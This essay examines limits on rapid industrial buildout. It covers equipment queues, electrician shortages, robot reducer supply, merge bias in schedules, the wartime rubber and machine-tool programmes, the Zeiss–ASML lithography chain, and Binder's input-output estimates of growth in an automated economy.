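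Waiting for equipment often takes longer than a record build. In Bisnow's *'A Hurricane's Coming'*, an account of an industry event in Dallas, builders described waiting years rather than weeks for generators and transformers. They had started ordering equipment years in advance and stockpiling it. That makes sense for each builder, but it keeps equipment from projects that could use it sooner. Unused steel in the shipyards had the same effect in 1942.

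Early ordering also requires builders to know what they will need. A contractor at the Dallas event complained that designs for AI data centres changed almost daily, and that customers sometimes switched from ordinary servers to AI chips halfway through construction. Those chips need more power and different cooling, so a builder can wait years for equipment that the customer no longer wants when it arrives.

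Gas turbines are the clearest example of how avoiding one delay can lead to another. Developers who copy xAI by using gas turbines instead of waiting for a grid connection may all end up waiting for the same few foundries that cast turbine blades and vanes.

### Electricians

The shortage of electricians may be the hardest to fix. Electricians account for 30–40% of the working hours in building a data centre, according to Bontigui and colleagues, who expect the United States to run short of them from 2027, especially in Texas and Ohio. Bontigui and colleagues consider most bottlenecks solvable but make an exception for trade labour, because spending more cannot quickly increase the number of electricians and pipefitters.

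Crusoe attracted the more than 9,000 workers its Abilene campus needed at its peak by raising wages 30%. Some of those workers presumably left other jobs. Bontigui and colleagues' model accounts for this by reducing the number of workers other states can reach as one state builds more. Higher wages should eventually bring more people into electrical work, but at first they mainly move existing electricians from one project to another.

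The forecast assumes that each gigawatt will keep needing the same amount of labour. It leaves out prefabrication, which requires fewer specialists on site for the same work and which builders are adopting partly because electricians are scarce. Bontigui and colleagues estimate that assembling the electrical rooms in a factory cuts the time to fit out the building from 5.5 months to 2.5, and the total time before a data hall is ready for its computers from 16.7 months to about 13.

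They expect prefabricated or modular designs to make up over 30% of operating capacity by the end of 2028. Adoption that fast would be very unusual in construction, and it would probably make the shortage smaller than they forecast. But the shortage is due to start a year or more before then, and prefabrication won't end it at sites that builders still wire by hand. These estimates also come from a single firm, using models that it sells to investors.

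### Huawei's Horinger data centre

Power is the input American developers complain about most. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia shows what can happen in a country with plenty of power. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, a study for Epoch AI, Cottier and Bye (2026) estimated the site's size from satellite images of cooling equipment, and what was inside from chip sales.

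They estimate that its computing capacity equals that of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips, with a 90% chance that the true figure is between 36,000 and 141,000. That makes it one of the largest AI data centres in China, but it has only about 7% of Colossus 2's capacity.

Part of the difference is in the chips. Huawei's main chip at the site has about 0.76 times the performance of an H100, while Nvidia's newer chips have 2.5 times. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates that the site has 170 megawatts of IT power, compared with the 946 megawatts Epoch AI estimated for Colossus 2 in June. By these estimates, Colossus 2 has five or six times as much power and gets about two and a half times as much computing from each megawatt.

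By August, Horinger had used only about 11% of the main chips sold, so Huawei could fill it faster by sending it a larger share. Other Chinese data centres would then get fewer chips, and the national shortage would remain.

Construction at Horinger has been slow too. Its buildings take about two years on average from starting the shell to running at nearly full capacity. One was almost structurally complete in February 2025, but Epoch AI estimates that it began operating only in May 2026. Huawei may have seen little reason to hurry if it had no chips to install, or it may build slowly anyway. In either case, a record build at Horinger would have given China very little extra computing.

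American export controls prevent Huawei from simply buying the inputs it lacks, especially high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI expects Nvidia's lead in usable memory to shrink from 73-fold in 2026 to 11-fold in 2028 as Chinese factories produce more. By then, however, Nvidia should get about nine times as much computing power from each gigabyte as Huawei does, up from nearly three times. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic memory supply in 2028, it would still produce only about 11% as much computing power as Nvidia.

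### Ten million robots a year

Denain and Rivière examined what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work. Companies made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, so making 10 million a year would mean increasing output about 600-fold.

The factories look manageable. Agility's RoboFab plant has 70,000 square feet and a target of 10,000 robots a year. Denain and Rivière assume it will reach 60% of that target. At that output per square foot, making 10 million robots a year would need around 110 million square feet, or about 20 plants on the scale of Tesla's in Texas. They estimate that building the plants would take 40,000 construction workers, or 2,000 per plant, and that running them would take another 40,000 to 120,000 people.

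Those labour figures are probably too low. Crusoe had more than four times as many people at Abilene as the figures include for each robot factory, although data centres need an unusual amount of electrical work. The plan is for RoboFab to employ 500 people, and the same number of workers per square foot would mean nearly 800,000 for 110 million square feet. Larger factories should need fewer workers per robot, but the saving would have to be more than sixfold to bring the total down to even the top of the estimated range. A large country could still find 800,000 workers if the robots were as valuable as assumed in the scenario.

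Parts are a tighter limit. A robot's joints need reducers, which are precise gearboxes that turn a motor's fast, weak rotation into slow, strong movement. The design that Denain and Rivière studied uses 6 planetary and 4 cycloidal reducers, among others. The world makes about 3 million of the first kind each year and 2 million of the second, so either would limit production to

3 million / 6 = 2 million / 4 = 500,000 robots a year.

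If builders put up all 20 factories in Tesla's 168 days, each would have enough reducers for only 25,000 robots, which is 5% of the 500,000 target. Even this assumes that robot makers get the world's entire output of reducers.

Other parts would limit production soon afterwards. Current output would supply enough torque sensors for about 1.25 million robots a year, enough precise position encoders for the same number, and enough servo motors for about 4.5 million. Cameras, batteries and bearings are much less of a problem because other industries already use them in huge numbers.

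Reducer makers can expand, since the work needs neither clean rooms nor the precision of chipmaking. Denain and Rivière think output could double by 2028 and quadruple by 2030 on existing plans, and grow 10- to 30-fold if demand surged. If the surge came at the end of 2027, manufacturers would spend much of 2028 building capacity. Denain and Rivière think 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year looks clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5 to 10 million plausible, but that anything above 15 million would need unusually good luck.

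These estimates assume that people manage the expansion and that robots don't help build more robots. Proponents of the fast-buildout view would expect both conditions to change, and Denain and Rivière agree that robots building robots would shorten the timeline after the first few waves of production.

### How quickly supply responds

The main reply to the queue argument is that queues change in response to prices. When turbines are scarce, their price rises, so suppliers build more of them and buyers look for alternatives. The premium gains nothing for the ten plants as a group, but it also pays for the next turbine factory.

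Wartime America offers some support for this. The government offered generous, low-risk contracts to companies, which rushed to fill them. Landon-Lane and Rockoff compare this to the California gold rush of 1849. The aluminium producer Alcoa tripled its output between 1941 and 1943, after earlier criticism that it was expanding too slowly.

Denain and Rivière collected several cases in which a sudden shock forced manufacturers to produce more. The last column shows when the tenth turbine in the ten-plant example would arrive if output started at four a year and grew smoothly at each case's rate from the first day.

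| Product and shock | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after | Tenth turbine arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| US tanks, Second World War | 2.57× | 4.47× | Month 12 |
| US fighter aircraft, Second World War | 1.25× | 2.8× | Month 15 |
| Soviet tanks, Second World War | 1.32× | 1.91× | Month 18 |
| US and EU artillery shells, war in Ukraine | About 1× | 1.7× | Month 19 |
| Small attack drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11× | 1.32× | Month 23 |

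With no growth, the tenth turbine arrives in month 30. Any of these growth rates would shorten the wait considerably, but none would bring the tenth plant close to a six-month record. The column's figures are also optimistic, because they assume that suppliers start expanding at once. The wartime governments could convert car factories and put military orders first, which private turbine buyers can't do.

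AI chips are a recent peacetime case. *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (You) reports that the total computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. That is nearly as fast as American fighter production grew. But some of the increase comes from better chips rather than more chips, and better chips still need power, buildings and workers to wire them.

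Substituting for a scarce input can help as much as producing more of it. If output of the input grows 1.7-fold in a year and each new plant needs 20% less of it, builders can complete 1.7/0.8 ≈ 2.1 times as many plants. Prefabricated electrical rooms, for example, save electricians' time. But the amount of an input needed per unit can also grow. Tesla's latest humanoid robot has about 50 actuators in each hand, and if other companies copied it, the number of reducers needed for each robot could triple or more.

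Fast construction still matters because the suppliers need factories too. In the fourth row of the first table, the turbine makers took 18 months to double their output, and the tenth plant opened in month 24. If they doubled it in nine months, the tenth plant would open halfway through month 20. Building the turbine factory at a record pace would help all the later plants, while building the power plants at that pace would help only the first few.

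## When one facility must exist before the next

A new turbine factory needs castings, and the foundry that makes them needs furnaces. If nobody has built the furnace works yet, the turbine factory can't ship anything until all three are running.

Two rules determine how long such a schedule takes. When each step has to wait for the one before, the times add up:

*T* = *t*₁ + *t*₂ + … + *t*ₙ.

When a step needs several inputs, and suppliers prepare them at the same time, the slowest one sets the date:

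*T* = max(*t*₁, *t*₂, …, *t*ₙ).

Real supply chains combine both. A factory waits for the last of its machines, and the maker of that machine waits for the last of its parts.

### Waiting for the slowest supplier

The invented factories used earlier to explain selection bias had a median build time of 24 months, with a standard deviation of 0.4 in the natural logarithm of build time. Suppose a car plant can open only when 20 suppliers have each built a factory of this kind, all starting on the same day and with independent build times. On average, the fastest supplier, which might become famous, finishes in just under 12 months, but the car plant has to wait just under 52 months for the slowest.

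| Suppliers needed | Average wait for the last one | Chance that all are ready within 36 months |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 26 months | 84% |
| 2 | 32 months | 71% |
| 5 | 40 months | 43% |
| 20 | 52 months | 3% |
| 100 | 66 months | Practically zero |

The variation that produces record speeds also lengthens this wait. If the standard deviation were 0.2 instead of 0.4, the slowest of 20 suppliers would take about 35 months on average, even though the median supplier would be no faster. A plant with many suppliers therefore gains more from making the slowest ones reliable than from making the fastest one quicker.

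Assuming that suppliers' delays are independent may overstate the wait. Suppliers often have the same problems, such as a steel shortage, so they tend to be late together. If half of the variance came from causes that affected all 20 suppliers equally, the average wait for the last one would be about 43 months.

Project schedulers call this effect merge bias because the extra delay arises where parallel paths merge. *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, guidance from the US Government Accountability Office, illustrates it with two tests that must both finish before a project is complete. If each has a 60% chance of finishing on time, the chance that both do is 36%. With a third test at the same odds, the chance that all three finish on time is 22%.

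GAO also describes a Coast Guard cutter whose schedule had 3,920 activities left in February 2011. Fifty-seven paths through the schedule converged on the ship's preliminary delivery, yet a review two months earlier had identified only one risk. If each path had an independent 99% chance of finishing on time, the delivery would have had a 56% chance of being on time. At 95% each, that chance would have been about 5%.

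PERT, a scheduling method that the US Navy developed in 1957–58 and used on the Polaris missile, leaves merge bias out. It replaces each uncertain duration with its average, finds the longest path and takes that path's length as the project's expected duration. As Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, explained, the answer is always optimistic. Suppose two parallel paths have the same average length μ, and their lengths follow independent bell curves with standard deviations σ₁ and σ₂. The expected time until both are finished is

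μ + √(σ₁² + σ₂²) / √(2π).

With an average of 24 months and standard deviations of 10 months, PERT's answer is 24 months and the correct one is about 29.6.

How much this matters depends on the project. *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (MacCrimmon and Ryavec, RAND Corporation, 1964) examined the size of the errors. According to *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (Sullivan and Hayya, 1978), the RAND study found an error in the expected duration of up to 33% in extreme cases, but under 5% or 10% in more realistic ones.

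That is reassuring for a project in which one path is much longer than the rest, since the others rarely determine the finish date. The bias grows when many paths have similar lengths and uncertain durations. *Bias in Pert Project Completion Time Calculations for a Real Network* describes one such project, where PERT would have led a manager to think the chances of finishing on time were very good when they were very poor. An industrial base expanding everywhere at once probably resembles this project more than the realistic cases in the RAND study, because each new plant waits for many other new plants.

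### Luck and method along a chain

Now suppose four of the invented factories form a chain, each starting when the one before is complete. The average total is 104 months. A builder in the fastest tenth takes 14.4 months or less, so if each plant has an independent one-in-ten chance of such a time, all four achieve it in

(1/10)⁴ = 1/10,000

of attempts.

This slightly exaggerates the difficulty, because one very fast plant can make up for a slower one. Four plants built in sequence at 14.4 months each would take about 57.5 months, and about 1 chain in 400 matches that total. But a forecaster who adds up four such records is still predicting a very unlikely outcome.

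Luck matters less in longer chains of plants, because good and bad luck tend to cancel out. The luckiest tenth of single plants take at least 40% less time than the median. The luckiest tenth of four-plant chains save at least 23%, and the luckiest tenth of ten-plant chains save at least about 15%.

A planner can use a better method at every plant, so its benefit does not average out in this way. In the earlier example where method and luck mattered equally, copying the record holder's method cut the typical build from 24 months to about 15. If the method worked equally well at all four plants, the average total would fall from 104 months to about 62. This supports the fast-buildout view, but it assumes that a method that works for one kind of factory also works for the others. Bad conditions that all the plants share, such as a slow permit office, do not average out either, because they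 delay every plant in the chain.

### Facilities that must exist and facilities that must grow

So far each plant has had to wait for another that did not yet exist. This existence dependence is fairly rare in a modern economy, where somebody already makes almost everything a factory needs. Capacity dependence, in which suppliers exist but don't make enough, is more common.

A chain of industries can expand years sooner if all of them already exist. Suppose the chain has three industries, and each takes 24 months to build or to double its output. If none of them existed, builders would have to create them in order, which would take 72 months. If all three already exist, they can start expanding on the same day. Output at the end of the chain could then double in about 24 months, as long as current production can equip all the new plants.

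Current production has other customers, however. For example, lathe makers might produce 1,000 lathes a year, and a new lathe works might need 200 lathes and be able to make 500 a year. If the makers set aside 200 lathes for one new works, capacity would rise to 1,500 a year, and other customers would lose only a fifth of that year's supply. If they used the full year's output to equip five new works, capacity would rise to 3,500 a year, but nobody else would get a lathe in the meantime. With capacity dependence, a chain's customers therefore give up some current output instead of waiting for every link to be built in turn.

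The order of construction also depends on whether a plant needs an input to be built or only to operate. A pump factory isn't finished until it has its lathes, but a bakery can be built before any flour is available. When an input is needed only for operation, builders can put up the supplier and the customer at the same time.

### Machine tools, 1940 to 1942

Machine tools, such as lathes, milling machines and grinders, are an example of capacity dependence because it takes machine tools to make them. Almost every American arms factory needed them when rearmament began in 1940. The industry was small but well established. Its shipments rose from roughly $440 million in 1940 to $775 million in 1941 and $1.3 billion in 1942, doubling about every 15 months, although higher prices probably account for some of the rise.

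Toolmakers increased production without waiting for new plants by adding shifts and passing work to other metalworking firms. The government also placed "pool orders" for standard machines before it knew which factories would use them, so that toolmakers could expand ahead of their customers' orders.

Tool shipments fell slightly in 1943, while munitions output, which depended on the tools already delivered, kept growing fast. The tools had to come first, but the two expansions overlapped heavily. Munitions output had also risen steeply in 1942, when the toolmakers were still growing.

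### Synthetic rubber

The American synthetic rubber programme was much closer to a case in which one facility must exist before the next. Field (2025) reports in *The World War II U.S. Rubber Famine* that Japan had cut off almost all American supplies of natural rubber by April 1942. The United States had hardly any synthetic production to replace them.

The main substitute was GR-S, the American equivalent of a German rubber called Buna-S. It was about three parts butadiene to one part styrene, so the programme needed plants to make both chemicals and polymerization plants to combine them. ICIS's *History of the synthetic rubber industry* (2008) lists 16 plants for butadiene, five for styrene, 15 for GR-S and two for butyl, a different rubber. The government spent about $750 million on all these plants.

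If *B* and *S* are the tons of butadiene and styrene available, and *P* is the capacity of the polymerization plants, the most GR-S they can make is roughly

min(*B*/0.75, *S*/0.25, *P*).

Finishing the polymerization plants early would therefore have gained nothing without butadiene. The Rubber Survey Committee, chaired by the financier Bernard Baruch, recognised this problem in its September 1942 report. It asked the government to adjust the pace of building the styrene and polymerization plants to get the most rubber in 1943. It also asked for no further substitutions in the existing plans, and for a programme to convert oil refineries to make another 100,000 short tons of butadiene, enough for about 119,000 long tons of rubber by the three-to-one recipe.

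According to Time's *Rubber Toward a Triumph*, the programme produced its first butadiene and rubber in May 1942. Large-scale production took about a year longer. The plant at Institute, West Virginia, which made both styrene and butadiene on site, the latter from alcohol, shipped its first rubber at the end of March 1943 and opened officially in June. Time expected plants with a combined capacity of 250,000 tons a year to be in production that month, all of them planned before Baruch's committee reported.

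PSLC, a teaching site about polymers, gives the output of GR-S:

| Year | GR-S output (tons) | Multiple of the year before |
|---|---|---|
| 1942 | 3,721 | – |
| 1943 | 182,259 | 49 |
| 1944 | 670,268 | 3.7 |
| 1945 | 756,042 | 1.1 |

(ICIS has 3,271 for 1942, so somebody has probably swapped two digits. It makes no difference to the story.)

The three-stage industry was able to grow from almost nothing to 670,000 tons a year in two years because the stages overlapped. The polymerization plants needed butadiene to run but not to be built, so builders could put them up before there was a large supply of it. Chemists also already knew how to make the rubber, so designers didn't have to wait for lessons from the first plant. If builders had finished each stage before starting the next, the programme might well have come too late for the war.

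Some of the growth required no new plants. In 1944 the three plants that made butadiene from alcohol ran at over 164% of their rated capacity.

The rubber programme is still weak evidence that chains of dependent facilities can be built at record speed. Denain and Rivière estimate that the industry grew 4.65-fold a year, the fastest of the shocks in their main comparison, but point out that it took four years to build even with wartime urgency and huge sums of government money. Rubber plants also had unusually high priority for much of this time, although they still had to compete for valves and pumps.

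### From mirrors to AI chips

Chipmakers print the finest patterns on the most advanced chips with extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which only the Dutch company ASML makes. They can cost $300 million each, according to RTÉ. ASML gets all its lenses, mirrors and other critical optics from one German company, Carl Zeiss SMT. In its *Annual Report 2025*, ASML states that Zeiss's production capacity limits how many machines ASML can make.

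**Optics.** Zeiss is adding 25,000 square metres of space for production and related work at Oberkochen. It broke ground in May 2022, and staff moved into the first new building, an office block, in July 2026, according to ZEISS (2026). Other buildings will follow in stages. Zeiss broke ground on a second factory, in Wetzlar, in spring 2023 and held the topping-out ceremony in June 2024, according to ZEISS (2024). The factory was still under construction two years later.

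These are not record builds, but the buildings may not be the hardest part. Tom's Hardware's *Zeiss expands German site that caps ASML's EUV scanner output* reports that Zeiss spends months machining each mirror for high-NA machines, the newest and largest type, and needs a vacuum chamber weighing more than 150 tons to check them. The article notes that more floor space doesn't shorten any of these steps. However, Zeiss can work on more mirrors at once if it has more space and equipment, so output can grow even if each mirror takes just as long.

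**Lithography machines.** ASML recorded sales of 48 EUV machines in 2025, including 44 of the standard low-NA type. In April 2026 it expected to ship 60 low-NA machines that year and to have capacity for 80 in 2027. By July it was planning about 65 in 2026 and about 85 in 2027, a 30% increase. It was also considering another 30% increase in 2028, which would bring annual output to about 110. At 30% growth a year, output doubles in about two years and eight months.

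Evertiq's *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028* (2026) reports that by October ASML was looking for ways to exceed the planned 30% increase in 2028, and some customers had asked about orders for 2029 and 2030.

ASML is also building each machine faster. TNW's *ASML plans to build EUV machines 30% faster* reports that a machine took about 22 weeks from the start of clean-room work to shipping, and that the company wants to cut this to 15 or 16. The customer's wait, which is more than a year, would fall by only six or seven weeks. The larger benefit would be freeing each clean-room space sooner. If space were the only limit, the same clean rooms could produce about 40% more machines (22/15.5 ≈ 1.4), but each of those machines would still need optics from Zeiss.

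**Fabs and chips.** A fab takes nearly two years to build and equip, going by VerWey's average. heise online's *Lithography systems* estimates that chips from a new production line reach the shops more than a year after a lithography machine arrives. The fab's owner can put up the building while waiting for the machine, so these periods overlap.

| Link | Time it takes now | Planned expansion |
|---|---|---|
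| Optics | Months to machine one high-NA mirror | New buildings at Oberkochen (begun 2022) and Wetzlar (begun 2023) |
| EUV machines | Over a year from order to delivery | About 30% more in 2027 and at least 30% more under study for 2028 |
| Fab | 682 days on average from construction start to production | Varies by chipmaker |
| Chips from a new line | Over a year after the machine arrives | Two memory makers expect shortages until 2028 or even 2030 |

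Suppose a chipmaker with no reserved machines had decided in December 2026 to build a fab. ASML had nearly sold out its 2027 production by July, so the machines would probably arrive in 2028 at the earliest, and the chips would go on sale in 2029. If the chipmaker put up the building in a record six months, the fab would still lack its most important machines for at least another six months.

This is nevertheless capacity dependence. Zeiss, ASML and the chipmakers are all expanding at the same time, and ASML's output is rising while the new optics buildings go up. If each link had to be complete before work on the next could begin, the sequence would take more than six years: four so far for the optics site at Oberkochen, which is still unfinished, one for the machines and one for the chips.

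Production of AI chips can grow even if ASML doesn't ship lithography machines any faster, so TNW slightly overstates the constraint when it concludes that the speed at which AI data centres can be built ultimately depends on how fast ASML ships them. The machines last for years, so even constant sales would add to the number in use. ASML also sells upgrades that let existing machines process more wafers, and chipmakers could use a larger share of their machines for AI chips. But these sources of growth have limits, and multiplying chip production tenfold will require many more machines.

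Expansion also depends on how far companies trust demand to last. According to Bits&Chips' *ASML determined not to be a bottleneck again in the chip upswing*, previous booms and busts may have made chipmakers cautious. When Musk announced Terafab, a planned chip plant that Intel has since joined, he complained that chipmakers' maximum comfortable rate of expansion was "much less than we would like". Bits&Chips points out that Terafab could simply move the bottleneck to ASML.

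### How much one slow link can matter

Amdahl's law gives the limit on how much anyone can speed up a chain when one part of it stays the same. The computer designer Gene Amdahl made the argument in 1967 about programs that can run only partly in parallel, but it applies equally to construction. If a share *p* of the lead time becomes *s* times faster and the rest doesn't change, the total speed-up is

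1 / [(1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*].

However large *s* becomes, the total can never exceed 1/(1 − *p*).

Suppose a chipmaker waits 13 months for a lithography machine and another 13 until the chips are on sale. If robots did the work after delivery four times faster, the total would fall from 26 months to just over 16, a speed-up of 1.6 times. Even if they did that work instantly, the chipmaker would still wait 13 months for the machine, so the overall speed-up could not exceed twofold.

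| Share of lead time that stays the same | Speed-up if the rest is 5 times faster | Speed-up if the rest takes no time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.6 | 10 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 4 |
| 50% | 1.7 | 2 |

A takeover skeptic could use this law to argue that a few slow steps will hold back any industrial expansion. There are two problems with doing so. The law concerns how long one chain takes, not how much an industry can produce. A mirror that takes six months to machine delays the first extra lithography machine by six months, but Zeiss could still double its output by working on twice as many mirrors. (The delay does matter for growth that compounds, which is why models of a whole economy need to account for construction lags.)

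It is also hard to know which steps can't be shortened. ASML now expects to cut nearly a third of its 22 weeks, partly by doing fewer tests and partly by using clean-room space it had reserved for research. A few years ago, the full 22 weeks might have seemed unavoidable for such a complex machine.

### Ways around a slow link

Builders can often start the next facility before the previous one is finished. In the earlier example, a furnace works, a lathe works and a pump factory were built one after another. Each took six months to build, and the first two each took three more months to make a first delivery, so the chain took 24 months. If each building needs its equipment only for the last two months of construction, builders could start the lathe works in month 5 and install its furnaces in month 9, and it could ship its first lathes in month 14. Builders could start the pump factory in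 month 10 and finish it in month 16, eight months sooner, without working faster at any site.

ASML similarly ships machines to some customers before final testing, which it completes at the customer's site. It also pays for some of Zeiss's expansion in advance. By the end of 2025, ASML had €1.91 billion in outstanding loans to Zeiss SMT and had made €1.19 billion in advance payments for optics, according to Tom's Hardware. Starting early is risky because the later facility may be useless if the earlier one fails or the design changes.

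A stockpile lets users keep going while suppliers expand. Field argues that the United States could have reduced its rubber shortage by stockpiling more or earlier, subsidizing domestic latex plants, or developing synthetic rubber sooner. Many people had foreseen the danger, but the country had done little on any of the three by the time of the attack on Pearl Harbor.

Stockpiles help less in an economy that grows very quickly. Suppose users have a year's worth of a material in storage, production stays constant and demand doubles every year. The stockpile would run out after about 17 months. That may be long enough to build one new plant, but users would need a far larger reserve to cover several plants that must be built one after another.

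Converting an existing facility can avoid the wait for a new one. The refineries that Baruch's committee wanted to convert already existed, so they needed new equipment but not a new site. Denain and Rivière give the more recent example of Ford's Louisville factory, where the company converted three million square feet from petrol to electric vehicle production in eight to ten months, less than half the usual time for a new factory in the West. But the number of suitable factories is limited, and each conversion ends the factory's previous production.

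Some links have no good substitute at present. Chipmakers can make less advanced chips without EUV machines, but the same computing then usually takes more chips and more electricity. That penalty is large at Huawei's Horinger site, although export controls on memory also contribute to it.

The most thorough solution is to redesign the product so that it no longer needs the slow link in its supply chain. Robot makers could avoid much of the extra demand for reducers by leaving out complicated hands. Denain and Rivière note that the robotics company Physical Intelligence has performed high-precision tasks with simple grippers, because better software compensated for them. A capable AI designer might find many more such changes, and designing around a shortage could be quicker than building the factories to end it.

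Small attack drones are simple enough that producers in the war in Ukraine could start in artisan workshops, without purpose-built factories, and output still reached more than two million a year. But the drones relied on motors, batteries and electronics that other industries already made in large numbers. Simplifying a product in this way works best when the remaining parts are common. It is much harder for a lithography machine, because its most difficult parts are the ones that make it useful.

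## How growth models use the records

The strongest argument for the fast-buildout view can assume ordinary construction times rather than Tesla's 168 days. Heavy industry already makes nearly everything it needs to expand, including steel, machine tools and buildings, but it can't make workers. If robots did the work, industry could use its output to expand and double in size about once a year, even with ordinary construction times.

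Binder has worked out this argument in the most detail, in a series of posts that begins with *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He assumes full automation but no other new technology. He leaves the question of whether robots could do all the physical work to the fifth part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*.

### What the tables record

An input-output table lists what each industry buys from every other industry. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In the United States, the Census Bureau surveys businesses every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis turns the answers into tables. The latest tables cover 2017. Binder explains that the entry for aluminium smelting might show how much electricity, ore and machining a smelter needs. Companion tables list the equipment and buildings that each industry holds.

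The entries are in dollars, but with about 400 industries they follow physical quantities fairly closely. In 1945 Leontief used his tables to project how much steel the country would need in 1950, and he came within a couple of percentage points. That is a good sign for the method, but projecting demand for one material over five years is much easier than projecting an economy rebuilt around robots.

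Write *x* for the list of every industry's yearly output. If nobody consumes anything, output has three uses:

- *Ax*, the materials that industries use up, such as the steel in a lathe.
- *Dx*, replacements for worn-out capital.
- *B*(d*x*/d*t*), new capital, where *B* lists the equipment and buildings needed per dollar of yearly output.

So

*x* = *Ax* + *Dx* + *B*(d*x*/d*t*).

If every industry grows at the same rate *g*, this becomes

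*x* − *Ax* − *Dx* = *gBx*.

Only one value of *g* satisfies this equation with a positive output for every industry. It is the maximum self-reproduction rate, also called the von Neumann growth rate after the mathematician John von Neumann, who showed how to calculate it. The solution also gives the mix of industries that can sustain this rate.

An invented economy with one industry shows how a doubling time is calculated. Suppose $100 of capital makes $120 of goods a year. Production uses up $50 of the goods and another $10 replaces worn-out machines, which leaves $60. If all $60 becomes new capital, the economy grows at 0.6 a year. At a steady rate *g*, output doubles in ln 2/*g*, or about 0.69/*g*, years, so this economy doubles in just under 14 months.

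Binder gets 0.61 a year from the real tables, assuming that labour is free and plants run as they do now. Tables for other rich countries give similar results.

### Why the economy doesn't already do this

People consume about four-fifths of what the American economy produces, and most of the rest replaces worn-out capital. Reinvesting more would bring little gain until robots could staff the extra factories.

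Binder thinks robots and computers would be cheap. He assumes a robot body costs $30,000 and, by working nearly all the time, does about $260,000 of work a year at human wages. In the fastest-growing economy, robot manufacturing is only 1.4% of output and data centres are 0.5%, while construction rises from 4.7% to 19.5% and machinery from 1.1% to 17.1%.

The table adds each cost in turn, for an economy with plants running around the clock apart from realistic maintenance.

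| What the calculation includes | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free labour | 0.85 | 0.82 years |
| Cost of robots and computing | 0.79 | 0.88 years |
| Costlier mining and fuel | 0.70 | 0.99 years |
| Construction and equipment lags | 0.59 | 1.17 years |
| An illustrative level of consumption | 0.32 | 2.2 years |

Construction lags add a little over two months to the doubling time, while consumption adds a year. The estimate is also fairly insensitive to the cost of robots. If robot bodies cost ten times as much and replacing labour took ten times as much computing, the figure in the second row would rise to 1.5 years.

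These are maximum rates. Vasco Grilo made this point when reposting Moorhouse's *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?* (2026), an interview with Binder. Grilo thought the analyses showed that an industrial explosion was possible but showed "very little about its likelihood". Binder answers that competition between companies and countries would push them to reinvest. If two equal economies could each grow at 0.8 a year, and one reinvested everything while the other reinvested only half, the first would be more than twice as large after two years.

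### Where the 168 days comes in

Binder mentions Tesla's plant only when he discusses construction lags. The table above uses an average lag of six months for structures and one month for equipment, not the plant's 168 days or the three to six months he hopes robot crews could achieve.

An average lag is shorter than a construction time. If a factory takes six months to build, the first steel sits idle for six months but the last machine is used almost immediately, so the average lag for each dollar of capital is about three months. An average lag of six months therefore means that factories take about a year to build, which is the fast end of the one to two years that Binder considers normal.

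Binder's main result requires every builder to be as fast as today's better builders, but not to match the record. His calculations for different lags show that matching the record would add little. The rates below include the cost of robots and computing and assume an equipment lag of just over a month, but they leave out mining costs and consumption.

| Average lag for structures | Construction time | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
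|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 0.75 | 11.1 months |
| 3 months | 6 months | 0.70 | 11.9 months |
| 6 months | 1 year | 0.66 | 12.6 months |
| 1 year | 2 years | 0.59 | 14.1 months |
| 2 years | 4 years | 0.48 | 17.3 months |

If builders finished every structure in six months instead of a year, the doubling time would fall by about three weeks. If every structure took four years, the economy would still double in under a year and a half.

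Small differences in growth compound. After ten years at these rates, the economy with six-month builds would be about nine times as large as the one with four-year builds, though both would have grown more than a hundredfold.

### The same result from one equation

In the third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder explains this with an economy that makes a single good. Each unit of capital produces *r* units of new capital a year, and new capital takes *L* years to come into use. The capital entering service today therefore came from the smaller stock that existed *L* years ago:

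d*K*/d*t* = *r* × *K*(*t* − *L*).

If capital grows steadily at rate *g*, the stock *L* years ago was smaller by a factor of e^(*gL*). Substituting this gives *g* = *r* × e^(−*gL*), or

*g* × e^(*gL*) = *r*.

*g* equals *r* when there is no lag. A lag lowers *g*, but slower growth also reduces the effect of the delay, which partly limits the drop.

The table gives solutions to this equation for two values of *r*. The first is 0.79, Binder's rate with plants running around the clock and the cost of robots included. The second is 2, an invented figure for an economy with much more productive capital.

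| Average lag | Doubling time if *r* = 0.79 | Doubling time if *r* = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.88 years | 0.35 years |
| 3 months | 1.04 years | 0.49 years |
| 6 months | 1.18 years | 0.61 years |
| 1 year | 1.43 years | 0.81 years |
| 2 years | 1.85 years | 1.15 years |

The lags reduce growth more here than in Binder's full model because they delay all capital, whereas his delay only structures, which are about half of it. When Binder applies a six-month lag to both structures and equipment, he gets a growth rate of 0.58. The equation gives 0.59, which is very close for a model with a single good.

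Near the six-month row, with *r* = 0.79, a 10% shorter lag raises the growth rate by only about 2%, while a 10% increase in output per unit of capital raises it by nearly 8%. Getting more output from finished plants therefore speeds up this economy's growth more than shortening construction by the same percentage.

Long-run growth is therefore less sensitive to construction speed than either side tends to assume. Tesla's record adds little support for yearly doubling, and slow construction doesn't rule out very fast growth. With *r* = 0.79, the average lag would have to be about 12.6 years for lags alone to stretch the doubling time to five years. By the half-the-build rule, factories would have to take 25 years to build.

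### When the records matter more

Each month of delay reduces growth more when capital can reproduce faster. In the right-hand column, where *r* = 2, an economy with three-month lags doubles in about six months, while one with one-year lags takes nearly ten months.

Binder goes on to argue that an automated economy would grow faster than his first estimate. Factories wouldn't need offices, for example, and builders might choose cheaper machines that wear out sooner, since a machine's performance in its thirtieth year would matter little if the economy doubled every year. He also considers returning to older production methods, which used more labour and less capital. His central estimate becomes a growth rate of 1 to 2 a year, or doubling every four to eight months.

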